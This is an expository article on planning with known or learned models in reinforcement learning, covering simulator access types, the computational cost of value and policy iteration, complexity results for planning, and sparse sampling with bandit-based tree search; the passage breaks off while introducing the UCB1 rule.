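# Planning with a Known or Learned Model, and Whether Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Can Do It

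## Planning, learning and the ways a model can be accessed

In artificial intelligence and operations research, planning means computing good actions from a model of an environment. Reinforcement learning means discovering good actions by trial and error in an environment that the agent does not know beforehand. A reinforcement learning algorithm can also be used for planning if it practises in a model that predicts the outcome of every action, instead of in the environment itself.

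Much of reinforcement learning theory aims at algorithms that need little experience, because real-world experience is slow and expensive to collect. Generating experience from a model takes only computer time. An algorithm that saves experience does not necessarily save computer time, and the difference matters most in problems with too many states for any computer to go through one by one.

### Markov decision processes

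Planning and learning both describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In backgammon against a fixed opponent, a state is a position together with a roll of the dice, an action is a legal move, and the reward might be 1 for winning and 0 otherwise.

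A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to every state. The horizon H is the number of steps over which reward counts. The agent begins in a start state, and the episode ends after it acts H times. Some authors instead let the process run forever and multiply the reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, at every further step. The two settings are much the same because distant rewards add little to the total. RL Theory's *Introductions*, the opening lecture of a University of Alberta course, shows that if each reward lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) steps adds at most ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, that is about 690 steps. As a rough approximation, people treat 1/(1 − γ), here 100, as the horizon.

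V*(s) is the largest expected total reward that any policy can collect from state s until the end of the episode. Q*(s, a) is the largest expected total if the agent takes action a first. (The step number counts as part of the state here, so the same backgammon position with five moves left and with fifty moves left makes two states.) The Bellman equation ties these functions together:

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V*(s′), summed over all next states s′

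V*(s) = the largest Q*(s, a) over all actions a

After the last step V* is zero. In words, the best total from here is the reward for the next action plus the average of the best totals from the states where that action may lead. An agent that has Q* needs nothing else to act optimally, because it can take the action with the largest value in each state. Backward induction, the finite-horizon form of value iteration, uses the equation to compute Q* at the last step, then V* at the last step, then Q* one step earlier, and so on back to the start.

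An agent that lacks P and r faces a statistical problem. It can learn what an action does only by taking it. As Foster and Rakhlin (2023) write in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, "there is no way to learn about the options one does not try". The usual measure of difficulty is sample complexity, the number of episodes the agent needs before its policy is close to optimal.

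An agent that has P and r needs no episodes. P and r determine V*, Q* and an optimal policy, so the agent only has to compute them. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, therefore call planning "a purely computational problem, not a statistical problem". They include planning with a model learned from data. The planner then finds a good policy for the learned model, and that policy's performance in the real environment depends on the model's accuracy.

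### Four kinds of access

The difficulty of the calculation depends a good deal on the form of the model. Researchers mainly study four forms: a full table, a global simulator, a local simulator and ordinary episodes. Each form can be used to simulate all the ones listed after it.

A full table lists every transition probability and every reward. With S states and A actions, it holds about S × S × A probabilities, and a planner can look up any of them and compute exact averages over next states. This is ideal for small problems. But if a state consists of 30 yes-or-no components, there are more than a billion possible states, and the table needs more than 10^18 probabilities for each action.

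A global simulator, which many papers call a generative model, replaces the table with a program. The caller names any state and any action, and the program returns a reward and one random next state. The program can be short even when the table would be enormous, since simulating a game takes only its rules. But the caller doesn't see the probabilities, so it has to repeat the same call many times to estimate an average over next states.

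The loss is easy to overlook because theorists often count simulator calls even where a table exists. *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a standard planning method that calls a global simulator J times for every combination of state, action and step, then plans with the observed frequencies. With S states, A actions and H steps, drawing the samples one at a time takes on the order of S × A × H × J operations. A simulator that holds the probability table can draw the final counts directly, with exactly the same distribution, in at most the order of S × S × A × H operations, which does not depend on J. With 100 states and a million samples per combination, the work for each combination falls from about a million operations to about a hundred, although the nominal number of samples is unchanged.

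A local simulator is more restrictive than a global one because the caller may start only from the start state or from a state the simulator has already returned. *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation* (Yin, Hao and colleagues, 2022) explains why one would accept this restriction. In a simulation of a robot arm moving objects, for example, a state consists of the positions, orientations and velocities of all the bodies. A planner that chooses these numbers freely will often produce a physically impossible state, such as one object stuck inside another. States that the simulator has produced are always valid. Local access therefore requires only a way to save the simulator's internal state and load it again later, which simulators widely support.

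The weakest form of access is through ordinary episodes, in which the agent begins at the start state, acts, sees what happens, and can go back only to the start. A robot in a real kitchen has only this kind of access. An online learner is an algorithm designed for this setting.

How much stronger access helps, which ranges from enormously to hardly at all, depends partly on what the algorithm knows beforehand. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) study a learner that receives a list of candidate policies and must find one nearly as good as the best of them. They prove that in general no algorithm can do this with a polynomial number of episodes, even with a local simulator and even if the list contains an optimal policy. Mhammedi and colleagues had shown that, under a condition on the MDP, a local simulator does make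 learning possible when the learner has a class of candidate value functions that contains Q*.

In planning, such impossibility proofs apply only to methods that treat the model as a black box and learn about it through calls. A planner that can read the table or the simulator's source code may have a shortcut that no sequence of calls would reveal.

### Counting calls and counting operations

Yin and colleagues distinguish a planner's query cost from its computational cost. Query cost is the number of calls to the simulator. Computational cost is the total number of arithmetic and logical operations the planner performs, including those between calls. They call a planner efficient in either measure if that measure does not depend on the number of states and is polynomial in the remaining quantities, such as the horizon, the number of actions and the accuracy required.

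A planner that does little computation also makes few queries, since each query takes at least one operation. The converse does not hold, because a planner could make only a hundred queries and still need an impractical amount of computation to work out which hypothesis fits the answers.

The amount of computation also depends on what the planner has to output. A full policy needs an entry for every state, so writing it out as a table takes time proportional to the number of states. RL Theory's *Local Planning* points out that an agent in the middle of a task only needs an action for its current state. A local planner takes that state, makes some calls to the simulator and returns one action. The agent carries out the action, reaches a new state and runs the planner again. Together, these runs of the planner define a policy that is never written out in full.

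The drawback is that the agent needs the simulator whenever it acts. Mhammedi and colleagues call a policy non-executable if choosing an action requires further simulator calls. An executable policy, such as a trained neural network that maps camera images to motor commands, requires none. Programs that play board games have time to search before every move, but a controller that has to react within a millisecond probably does not. The distinction also matters when counting simulator calls. A planner that uses n calls per action uses n × H calls in every episode of H steps, whereas a planner that returns an executable policy makes calls only while computing that policy.

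### Running a learner inside the model

When the state space is too large for a table, one option is to run an online reinforcement learning algorithm with the model in place of the environment. A wrapper program sets the model to the start state at the beginning of each episode. When the algorithm picks an action, the wrapper samples a reward and a next state from the model and returns them. If the algorithm requires a local simulator, the wrapper also restores earlier states on request. The algorithm receives exactly what a real environment with the same probabilities would have given it, so every theorem about its performance in an unknown MDP applies to the MDP defined by the model.

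The planner's output depends on the learner's guarantee. The learners that Mhammedi and colleagues study produce an executable policy whose expected reward is within ε of the optimum, and the planner can return that policy unchanged.

Many other learners come with a bound on regret, the total reward by which they fall short of an optimal policy over T episodes. For these, Weisz, Amortila and colleagues (2021), in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability*, note that the planner can recommend the action that the learner used most often at the start state. A short count shows why this works. Suppose the most frequent first action is worth Δ less than the best one. With A actions to choose from, the learner took it in at least T/A episodes and lost at least Δ in each, so its regret is at least Δ × T/A. Turned around, Δ is at most A × regret/T, which shrinks to zero if regret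 grows more slowly than T. (If the learner randomises, this holds up to sampling noise.)

The planner can also get a whole policy from a regret bound by randomly picking one of the T policies that the learner used. The expected shortfall of that policy is regret/T.

The total bill is

cost = N × H × c + L

where N is the number of simulated episodes, c is the cost of one simulator call, and L is all the computation that the learner does on its own account. The factor H is there because an episode is a string of H calls; *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same rate of exchange between episodes and calls to a global simulator.

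Sample complexity theorems bound N but not L. This is reasonable for learning in the world, where a day of computation between two clinical trials, for example, is negligible compared with the trials. Foster and Rakhlin state that their monograph does not systematically address computational complexity. Inside a model, however, N × H × c and L both measure work done by the same computer, so a learner with a tiny N and an exponential L is useless as a planner. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore claim only that any *computationally efficient* learner immediately gives an efficient planner. Their paper contains one algorithm that meets this condition under extra assumptions (RVFS) and one that does not (SimGolf).

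Even a learner with a small L may be a poor fit for the job, because it was designed for a world without resets. Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026), in *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, distinguish solving a simulator from learning in deployment, where the agent has one environment and every reward counts. When solving a simulator, only the final policy matters. The program can also run many copies of the simulator at once, return to a chosen state, and sample several outcomes of the same action. They recommend measuring total computation for solving simulators and list sample efficiency under learning in deployment. They write that an algorithm designed for deployment will still run in a simulator, but will perform well below what is possible there.

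They illustrate this with PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, on MountainCar, a small benchmark in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. A version of PPO that restarted from random states during the first two million steps, then continued without resets, ended with a better policy than ordinary PPO. This is one toy problem with a deliberately crude reset rule, so it shows that resets can help but gives little evidence of how large the gain usually is.

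### A combination lock with 20 steps

A standard example that illustrates the different requirements is a lock with 20 steps and two buttons at each step. The right button leads to the next step, and the other leads to a dead end, where the agent stays until the episode ends. The only reward is 1, received at step 20 if the agent has pressed the right button at every step. As an MDP, the lock has 20 layers with two states in each, "on track" and "dead end", and two actions per state.

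With the full table, backward induction finds the best button at every step in 20 × 2 × 2 = 80 look-ups. At step 20, pressing the correct button while on track is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. At step 19, pressing the correct button while on track is also worth 1, because it leads to a state worth 1. The same calculation repeats back to step 1.

A local simulator is nearly as good. The planner tries both buttons in every state it has found, which takes at most 80 calls because each layer has only two states. It then runs backward induction on the results.

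Random exploration in ordinary episodes finds the reward only if all 20 presses happen to be right, which occurs once in 2^20 episodes on average, or about once in a million. At 20 steps per episode, that is about 21 million simulator calls before the first reward, and until then the learner has nothing to improve on. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces this type of example back at least to Koenig and Simmons. It also shows that Q-learning, a basic method that updates a table of action values after every step, has the same problem if its values start at zero and it explores by occasional random actions, because no entry in the table changes as long as every reward is zero.

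An optimistic learner avoids the trap by assuming the best about whatever it has not tried. Because nothing in this lock is random, the learner can record the outcome of each state-action pair it tries, assume that every untried pair leads to a reward of 1, and follow the policy that looks best under that assumption. The reward it predicts for that policy is never below the true optimum of 1. If an episode passes only through recorded pairs, the prediction is exact, so the episode succeeds. Every failed episode therefore includes at least one new pair, and since there are at most 80 pairs, there are at most 80 failures.

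| Method | Access | Look-ups or simulator calls | Further computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | Full table | 80 look-ups | None |
| Trying both buttons in every state found | Local simulator | At most 80 calls | One backward induction |
| Random exploration | Episodes | About 21 million calls | Almost none |
| Optimistic learner | Episodes | At most 1,620 calls (81 episodes) | Up to 81 backward inductions, about 6,500 look-ups |

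Theorems for MDPs with random transitions take the same form. UCB-VI, an optimistic algorithm that Foster and Rakhlin analyse, estimates the transition table from counts and gives every entry a bonus that shrinks as the learner tries that entry more often. Before each episode it runs backward induction on the result. If the rewards of an episode sum to at most 1, UCB-VI's regret over T episodes is at most of the order of H × S × √(A × T), up to logarithmic factors, and a more careful bonus reduces this to √(H × S × A × T), the best possible rate. For the lock, H × S × A is 80, so at the better rate, ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of failed episodes falls to a tenth after roughly 8,000 episodes. Doubling the lock to 40 steps doubles that number, whereas random exploration would go from needing a million episodes to needing a trillion.

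Before every episode, the optimistic learner solves a complete planning problem, as large as the original one, on a table that it has partly made up. Someone who already had the true table would need to run backward induction only once. In a lock this small, the extra computation is harmless. In a large state space, there is no table to run backward induction on, and the search for the most favourable hypothesis, which makes up most of L, can become the hardest part of the work. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) gives this as a reason to look beyond optimism. On a similar chain of N steps, an optimistic learner needs a number of episodes proportional to N, while one that acts on a randomly drawn plausible value function needs at most about 2N. The randomised learner gains nothing on the chain, but in complex problems its approach can lead to algorithms that a computer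 can run where optimism does not.

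## Models written out as tables, and why large state spaces rule them out

Backward induction works on the 20-step lock because it can start from the lock's last step. A problem with discounted rewards has no last step, so a planner with a full table can instead use value iteration, policy iteration or linear programming, all of which date from around 1960. We assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy is worth more than H = 1/(1 − γ).

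### Value iteration

Value iteration keeps one number v(s) for each state, usually starting from zero. In each sweep it replaces every v(s) by

the largest value of r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) over all actions a

The sum can run over all S states, and there are S × A pairs of a state and an action, so a sweep takes on the order of S²A operations. Because the rewards are exact, any error comes from the old values. The formula averages these values and multiplies the result by γ, so each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ. That error is at most H at the start, so it is at most γ^k × H after k sweeps.

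When the planner stops, it picks the action in each state that looks best under v. The resulting policy can lose more than the error in v, because it may repeat a small mistake at every step. *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* (Jamieson) bounds the loss by 2H times the largest error in the estimated action values. With γ = 0.9, and so H = 10, this guarantees a loss of at most 1 after 50 sweeps. *Large scale learning and planning in reinforcement learning* (Szepesvári, 2021) gives a total on the order of H × log(H²/δ) × S²A operations for a permitted loss of δ. If the process instead ends after H steps, backward induction needs H sweeps, or H × S²A operations, and leaves no error.

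In the discounted setting, value iteration only approaches the exact answer. When two actions are worth almost the same, value iteration may need many sweeps to rank them correctly, and the number of sweeps depends on how close the two values are as well as on S and A. *Strong Polynomiality of the Value Iteration Algorithm for Computing Nearly Optimal Policies* (Feinberg and He, 2020) therefore fixes the discount factor, the size of the rewards and the accuracy, and under those conditions bounds the computation by a polynomial in the number of state-action pairs.

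### Policy iteration and linear programming

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1960, works with a complete policy π and alternates two steps:

1. Compute the value of π in every state by solving S linear equations, V(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′). Ordinary elimination takes on the order of S³ operations.
2. In every state, switch to the action that would be best if the agent took it once and followed π from then on. This takes on the order of S²A operations.

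If no state switches actions, π is optimal. Otherwise the new policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one, so the method never returns to an old policy. Since there are only A^S policies, it must eventually stop at an exact optimum. But A^S is too large to be a useful bound on the number of rounds (it is about 10^30 with 100 states and two actions), and researchers did not prove a useful one for another fifty years.

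The linear programme treats the values v(s) as unknowns. It minimises their sum, subject to the constraint

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) for every state s and action a

V* meets these constraints. Any other v that meets them is at least as large as V* in every state, because a sweep of value iteration never raises such a v in any state, and repeated sweeps converge to V*. The minimum is therefore V*. The programme has S unknowns and S × A constraints, and general-purpose solvers take time polynomial in S, A and the number of digits in the table.

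The simplex method, a classic solver for linear programmes, is closely related to policy iteration. When it solves the linear programme for an MDP, each intermediate solution corresponds to a policy, and each step changes the action in a single state, whereas Howard's policy iteration updates the actions in all states at once. Under Dantzig's rule, the simplex method makes the change with the largest immediate improvement, Q(s, a) − V(s) under the current policy, and then evaluates the new policy before changing another action.

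### How many rounds policy iteration takes

Zhong and Ye (2026) distinguish polynomial from strongly polynomial methods in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. A polynomial method may take longer if the numbers in the table have more digits. A strongly polynomial method never needs more than a polynomial number of calculation steps in S and A, however many digits the numbers have.

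Yinyu Ye proved in *The Simplex and Policy-Iteration Methods Are Strongly Polynomial* (2011) that Howard's policy iteration and the simplex method with Dantzig's rule both run in strongly polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. In *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, Bruno Scherrer later tightened the bound for Howard's method to the order of S × A × H × log H rounds.

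The condition on the discount factor matters because the bound is proportional to H. Setting γ = 0.999999 takes only six decimal places but makes H a million, and a γ with 60 decimal places can make H 10^60. If γ is part of the input, the bound can therefore be exponential in the length of the input.

In September 2026, Zhong and Ye showed in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* that Howard's method can take a number of rounds exponential in S, even on MDPs with no randomness and at most two actions per state. Earlier exponential examples needed random transitions.

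The construction makes Howard's policy iteration count in binary. Groups of states represent the bits of a number, and the action chosen in each group sets its bit to 0 or 1. The rewards make the gain from setting the lowest 0 to 1 larger than the loss from resetting all the bits below it to 0, so policy iteration improves the policy by repeatedly adding one to the number. By the paper's formula, a counter with d bits needs 118d + 9 states. With a 30-bit counter, which has 3,549 states, policy iteration goes through about a billion policies.

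Dantzig's rule does not have this problem on deterministic MDPs. Post and Ye had already proved in *The simplex method is strongly polynomial for deterministic Markov decision processes* (2012) that it needs only polynomially many steps, whatever the discount factor. Zhong and Ye prove a similar result for a version of the rule that maximises average reward per step. They attribute the difference between the two methods to a lack of coordination in Howard's method, which picks the best change for each state using the same old values, without accounting for the changes it is making in other states.

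The new result is consistent with Ye's 2011 theorem because the discount factor in the construction approaches 1 as the number of states grows, rather than staying fixed. The discount factor is 1 − 1/(4^S × r), where r is the largest reward in absolute value before a uniform shift. For the 30-bit counter, H is more than 10^2136, so the 2011 bound permits more than 10^2136 rounds, far more than a billion. At γ = 0.99, the polynomial bound still applies to every MDP, including this one.

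The exponential case therefore matters little for most planning problems. *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that the method works well in practice, and that rewards 10^2136 steps away rarely matter. The size of the table is a much more common obstacle.

### Reading the table or sampling from it

All three methods read the whole table at least once. *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* (Chen and Wang, 2017) proves that no planner can avoid this in the worst case, even if it makes random choices and returns only an approximate answer.

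In their example, a third of the states are good and give a reward of 1 at every step forever. Another third are bad and give no reward, and a single neutral state gives 1/2 at every step. In each of the remaining states, one action leads to the neutral state and all the others normally lead to bad states. The planner should therefore go to the neutral state unless one of the other actions leads to a good state. With γ = 0.9, such an action raises the value of its state from 4.5 to 9. Its row differs from an ordinary row in two entries, and nothing elsewhere in the table indicates where it is. To find it with probability 9/10, a planner must read a sizeable share of the S²A entries. The theorem covers every permitted loss up to γ/(4(1 − γ)), which is 2.25 here.

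*Truncated Variance Reduced Value Iteration* (2024) gives an algorithm that comes close to this limit. It reads each nonzero entry once to prepare the table for sampling, then needs only on the order of S × A × H² further operations, up to logarithmic factors.

A planner that has a global simulator instead of a table can call the simulator n times for every state-action pair and plan with the observed frequencies. Jamieson shows that n can be smaller than S, even though each row contains S unknown probabilities. To find one good policy, the planner mainly needs an accurate average of V* over the next states, which is one number per pair, rather than an accurate estimate of every probability. V* lies between 0 and H, so the average over n samples is typically off by at most about H/√n, however many next states are possible.

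An error of this size at every step can add up to H²/√n over the horizon, which suggests that n has to be about H⁴/δ². The true requirement is a little lower. The random variation in V* from one step to the next can't be as large as H at every step, because the total reward itself never exceeds H. Using this, Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that a total of

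S × A × H³/δ² calls

is enough to estimate Q* to within δ, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can do it with fewer. An accurate Q* does not automatically give an equally good policy. According to *A View of the Certainty-Equivalence Method for PAC RL* (2025), later work showed that the same number of calls also yields a policy with loss at most δ, first for δ up to √H and then for the whole range.

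Sampling from a model can take less computation than reading its full table, even when the planner already has the table. In a problem with a million states, ten actions, H = 10 and δ = 1, the table has 10^13 entries to read, while sampling takes 10^10 calls, or a thousand for each state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms. Planning after sampling also takes less work, because each row of the estimated table has at most a thousand nonzero entries. A sweep of value iteration then takes about 10^10 operations, and 50 sweeps take 5 × 10^11.

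The advantage depends on the numbers. Sampling needs fewer operations than reading a full table only if S is larger than H³/δ²:

| States | H | Permitted loss δ | Table entries (A = 10) | Simulator calls (A = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10 | 1 | 10^7 | 10^7 |
| 10^6 | 10 | 1 | 10^13 | 10^10 |
| 10^6 | 10 | 0.1 | 10^13 | 10^12 |
| 10^6 | 100 | 1 | 10^13 | 10^13 |

How much computation sampling saves also depends on how the computer stores the model. To sample from a row of plain probabilities, a program adds up entries until the total passes a random number, which can take up to S look-ups. It can prepare all the rows for fast sampling, but this takes S²A operations, which cancels the saving. If the rows contain running totals instead, the program can find the next state by binary search, in about 20 look-ups for a million states. For tables in this form, Chen and Wang's lower bound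 drops to the order of S × A × H/δ. They conjecture that planning gets easier in general when the planner can sample from the model immediately.

Many real tables are also mostly zeros. If each action can lead to only five states, the table for the million-state problem has 5 × 10^7 nonzero entries, and reading a list of them takes much less computation than drawing 10^10 samples.

### How large real problems are

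Sampling removes one factor of S from the computation, but the other remains because the planner still has to visit every state. Szepesvári estimates that backgammon has about 10^20 states. A computer that processes a billion states per second would need more than 3,000 years to process each one once. Storing one byte per state would take 100 million terabytes.

For Go, the same lecture gives 10^172 board positions. This is roughly 3^361, the number of ways to leave each of the 361 points empty or put a black or white stone on it, so it includes some positions that the rules forbid. Even without those, the list would be too long for any computer to ever go through.

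The third example is a dexterous robot arm whose state consists of 60 continuous numbers. It has infinitely many possible states, so a planner that uses a table has to round the numbers. Rounding each number to one of ten values gives a table of 10^60 states. Rounding to one of two values would be too coarse to control an arm, and would still give about 10^18 states. Each additional joint multiplies the count again, an effect Richard Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

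Szepesvári concludes that all planners that make no further assumptions need computation that is either at least proportional to S × A or exponential in H. For the exponential kind, which plans only from the current state, computation need not grow with the number of states, but his lecture gives typical horizons of 100 to more than 1,000 steps.

### Models given as rules

Nobody stores Go as a table, because its rules fit on a page. Complexity theory covers the general question of how much a planner can gain by reading a model's rules instead of only looking up table entries or drawing samples.

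In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk call a table a flat representation and contrast it with a propositional one, in which a state specifies which statements in a fixed list are true. Their sand-castle example has two statements, "there is a moat" and "there is a castle", and hence four states. Digging creates a moat with probability 1/2. Building a castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one, and a failed attempt may destroy the moat. A small decision tree for each action and statement describes these effects. With n statements there are 2^n states, but the description can stay short if each tree is small.

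Such a description also works as a fast simulator. To draw a next state, a program flips a suitably weighted coin for each statement in turn. Since each step takes little computation, any difficulty in planning with succinct models comes from the number of possible futures.

Complexity theorists measure a problem's difficulty relative to the length of its input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. Theorists generally believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

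When the model is a table, the planning problem is to decide whether some policy earns at least a given amount. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved that this problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. Many parallel processors most likely cannot speed it up dramatically, although they can if the MDP is deterministic. These results assume that the agent sees the state. If the agent gets only partial observations, planning is PSPACE-complete even when the model is a table.

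When a model is written as rules instead of a table, deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches a goal is PSPACE-complete, even if the agent sees everything and nothing is random. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) proves this for models in which every action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and postconditions, which hold afterwards. For example, unlocking a door requires a key and leaves the door unlocked. The result holds even if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions. The proof translates the steps of an arbitrary computer with limited memory into actions, so that finding a plan amounts to predicting the outcome of the computer's computation.

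Plans in these models can be exponentially long, but planning stays hard even when they are short. If actions can only make statements true and never false, the shortest plan has at most as many steps as there are statements. Bylander shows that deciding whether a plan exists is still NP-complete in this case, so theorists expect no polynomial-time algorithm for it. Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help either. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1 and everything else 0. A planner whose policy always comes within one half of the optimum would reach the goal at least half the time whenever a plan exists, so a few simulated runs would reveal whether one does.

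Random outcomes make planning harder. Littman and colleagues report that planning with a propositional model is PSPACE-complete if the number of steps is polynomial, and EXP-complete if there is no such limit. EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time, and its complete problems have been proved, not just conjectured, to have no polynomial-time algorithm.

This is consistent with the result for tables. Value iteration takes time polynomial in the number of states, but n true-or-false statements give 2^n states, so the running time grows exponentially with n even when the rules fit on a page.

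These hardness results cover planners that analyse the rules in any way, as well as those that only call a simulator. They also limit learning algorithms. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that planning hardness bounds "what any amount of data can buy". An agent with unlimited experience would at best know the rules perfectly, and would still have to work out what to do. If some learner needed few episodes and little computation in every environment with a short description, the wrapper that turns a learner into a planner could run it inside the model and solve these planning problems quickly. So no such learner exists if the usual beliefs about complexity are right.

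Worst-case results don't rule out efficient methods for particular kinds of problems. Bylander proves that planning takes polynomial time if every action has a single postcondition and no precondition requires a statement to be false. A slightly modified version of the blocks world, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, meets these conditions. The planner can put all the blocks on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, without searching through the possible arrangements. Every efficient planner for large state spaces has to rely on some structure in the problem, whether in the rules, the length of the horizon or the shape of the value function.

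## Sparse sampling and Monte Carlo tree search

A short horizon is one kind of structure that a planner can use. If only the next H steps matter, a local planner can look ahead from the current state and ignore every state it cannot reach in H steps. In a deterministic environment, it can try every sequence of H actions, which takes on the order of A^H simulator calls with A actions per state. RL Theory's *Online Planning* points out that the number of calls does not depend on the number of states.

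Random transitions make looking ahead harder, because a single action may lead to any of a million next states. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the planner needs to sample only a limited number of these states. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s, also samples possible futures, but it samples more where the results so far look promising.

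### Sparse sampling

Sparse sampling estimates how much each action is worth in a state s when h steps remain:

1. For each action a, it calls the simulator m times on (s, a) and receives m next states s₁, …, s_m.
2. It estimates the value of each of these states by running the same procedure there with h − 1 steps remaining.
3. It averages the m values and adds the reward for the action.
4. It uses the largest result over all actions as the value of s.

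In symbols,

Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1/m) · Σ V_{h−1}(s_i), summed over the m sampled states

V_h(s) = the largest Q_h(s, a) over all actions a

and V_0 is zero everywhere. This is the Bellman equation with a sample average in place of the exact one. (A discounted version multiplies the average by γ.) Suppose m = 3, there are no immediate rewards, and the states sampled for the left button have estimated values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, while those for the right button have 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1. The left button is then worth 0.6 and the right one 0.5, so the state is worth 0.6, and the level above uses that number in its own average.

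The planner starts from the current state with h = H and takes the action with the largest estimate. It then builds a new tree from the next state. It needs only a local simulator, because it queries only states that the simulator has already returned.

As with sampling from a global simulator, the planner needs only an accurate average over the next states, not the probability of each one, so m can be much smaller than the number of possible next states. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality the average of m independent samples differs from the true average by more than λ with probability at most 2·exp(−2mλ²), regardless of the number of states.

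The values in that average are estimates from the level below. If each is off by at most α, so is their average, and choosing the largest does not increase the error. So each level adds at most λ, and the total error at the root is at most H × λ.

For this to work, every average in the tree has to be accurate. The tree contains at most about (mA)^H averages, so the probability that at least one fails is at most (mA)^H × 2·exp(−2mλ²). The exponential shrinks so fast that m only needs to grow with the logarithm of the tree's size, which is H × log(mA). States outside the tree don't affect this bound. The states inside the tree are random, and RL Theory deals with this by following the order in which the planner builds the tree. When the planner first reaches a state, it has not yet drawn that state's samples, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies to them.

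The drawback is the size of the tree. Every state in it has m × A children, so a tree of depth H has (mA)^H leaves. With two actions and ten samples per action, a tree of depth 5 has 20^5 = 3.2 million leaves, and one of depth 10 has about 10 trillion:

| Depth H | Leaves, (mA)^H with A = 2 and m = 10 | Time at a million simulator calls per second | Action sequences, A^H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3 seconds | 32 |
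| 10 | 1.0 × 10^13 | 4 months | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 3 trillion years | about a million |

These times are for a single action, and ten samples are far too few for the guarantee. With A = 2 and H = 5, the argument above requires tens of thousands of samples per action to bring the error at the root below 0.1 with 95% confidence. The tree would then have more than 10^24 leaves.

Kearns and colleagues suggest some ways to reduce computation. If the same state turns up twice at the same depth, the planner can keep one copy. In a discounted problem, it can also take fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less, and one such scheme reduces the running time to about its square root. The planner can also stop early and use a rough estimate of V* at the leaves instead of zero. Discounting multiplies the estimate's error by γ^H at the root, so with γ = 0.9 and a depth of H = 10,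 about a third of the error remains.

### Why no planner can avoid A^H in general

None of these tricks removes the exponential dependence on H, and Kearns and colleagues prove that no planner with only a simulator can avoid it in every MDP. Their example is a binary tree of depth H in which each action leads to a different child. Only one of the 2^H leaves, chosen at random, gives a reward. Each simulator call reveals whether only one particular leaf has the reward, so the planner has to check a sizeable share of the leaves, even with a global simulator that allows it to query any leaf directly. With A actions per state, the same argument gives a lower bound that grows as A^H.

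In the combination lock, all wrong buttons at a step lead to the same dead end, so an optimistic learner can rule out each one after trying it once. In the tree, every sequence of actions ends in a different place, so a failed attempt rules out only the sequence that was tried.

The remaining gap between A^H and (mA)^H narrows if each action has at most B possible next states, because the planner can then merge duplicates. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (Jonsson, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) shows that sparse sampling then needs on the order of H⁵ × (AB)^H/ε² calls for an error of ε.

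### Bandits and the UCB1 rule

Sparse sampling puts as much computation into bad actions as into good ones. Ruling out half of the actions at every step would reduce the work by a factor of 2^H. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) proposed identifying the bad actions during the search, using a rule from a simpler learning problem.

In the multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler chooses one of K slot machines at each play without knowing their average payouts. The gambler wants to play the best machine as often as possible, but can only identify it by trying them all. This is in effect an MDP with one state and a horizon of one step. Regret is the expected loss compared with always playing the best machine.

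Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a simple rule called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". After trying each machine once, the gambler always plays the machine with the largest value of

average payout so far + √(2 · ln t / n)

where t is the total number of plays and n is the number of plays of that machine. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. Hoeffding's inequality implies that a machine's true average exceeds this sum with probability at most 1/t⁴, provided that payouts lie between 0 and 1 and each machine's average never changes.

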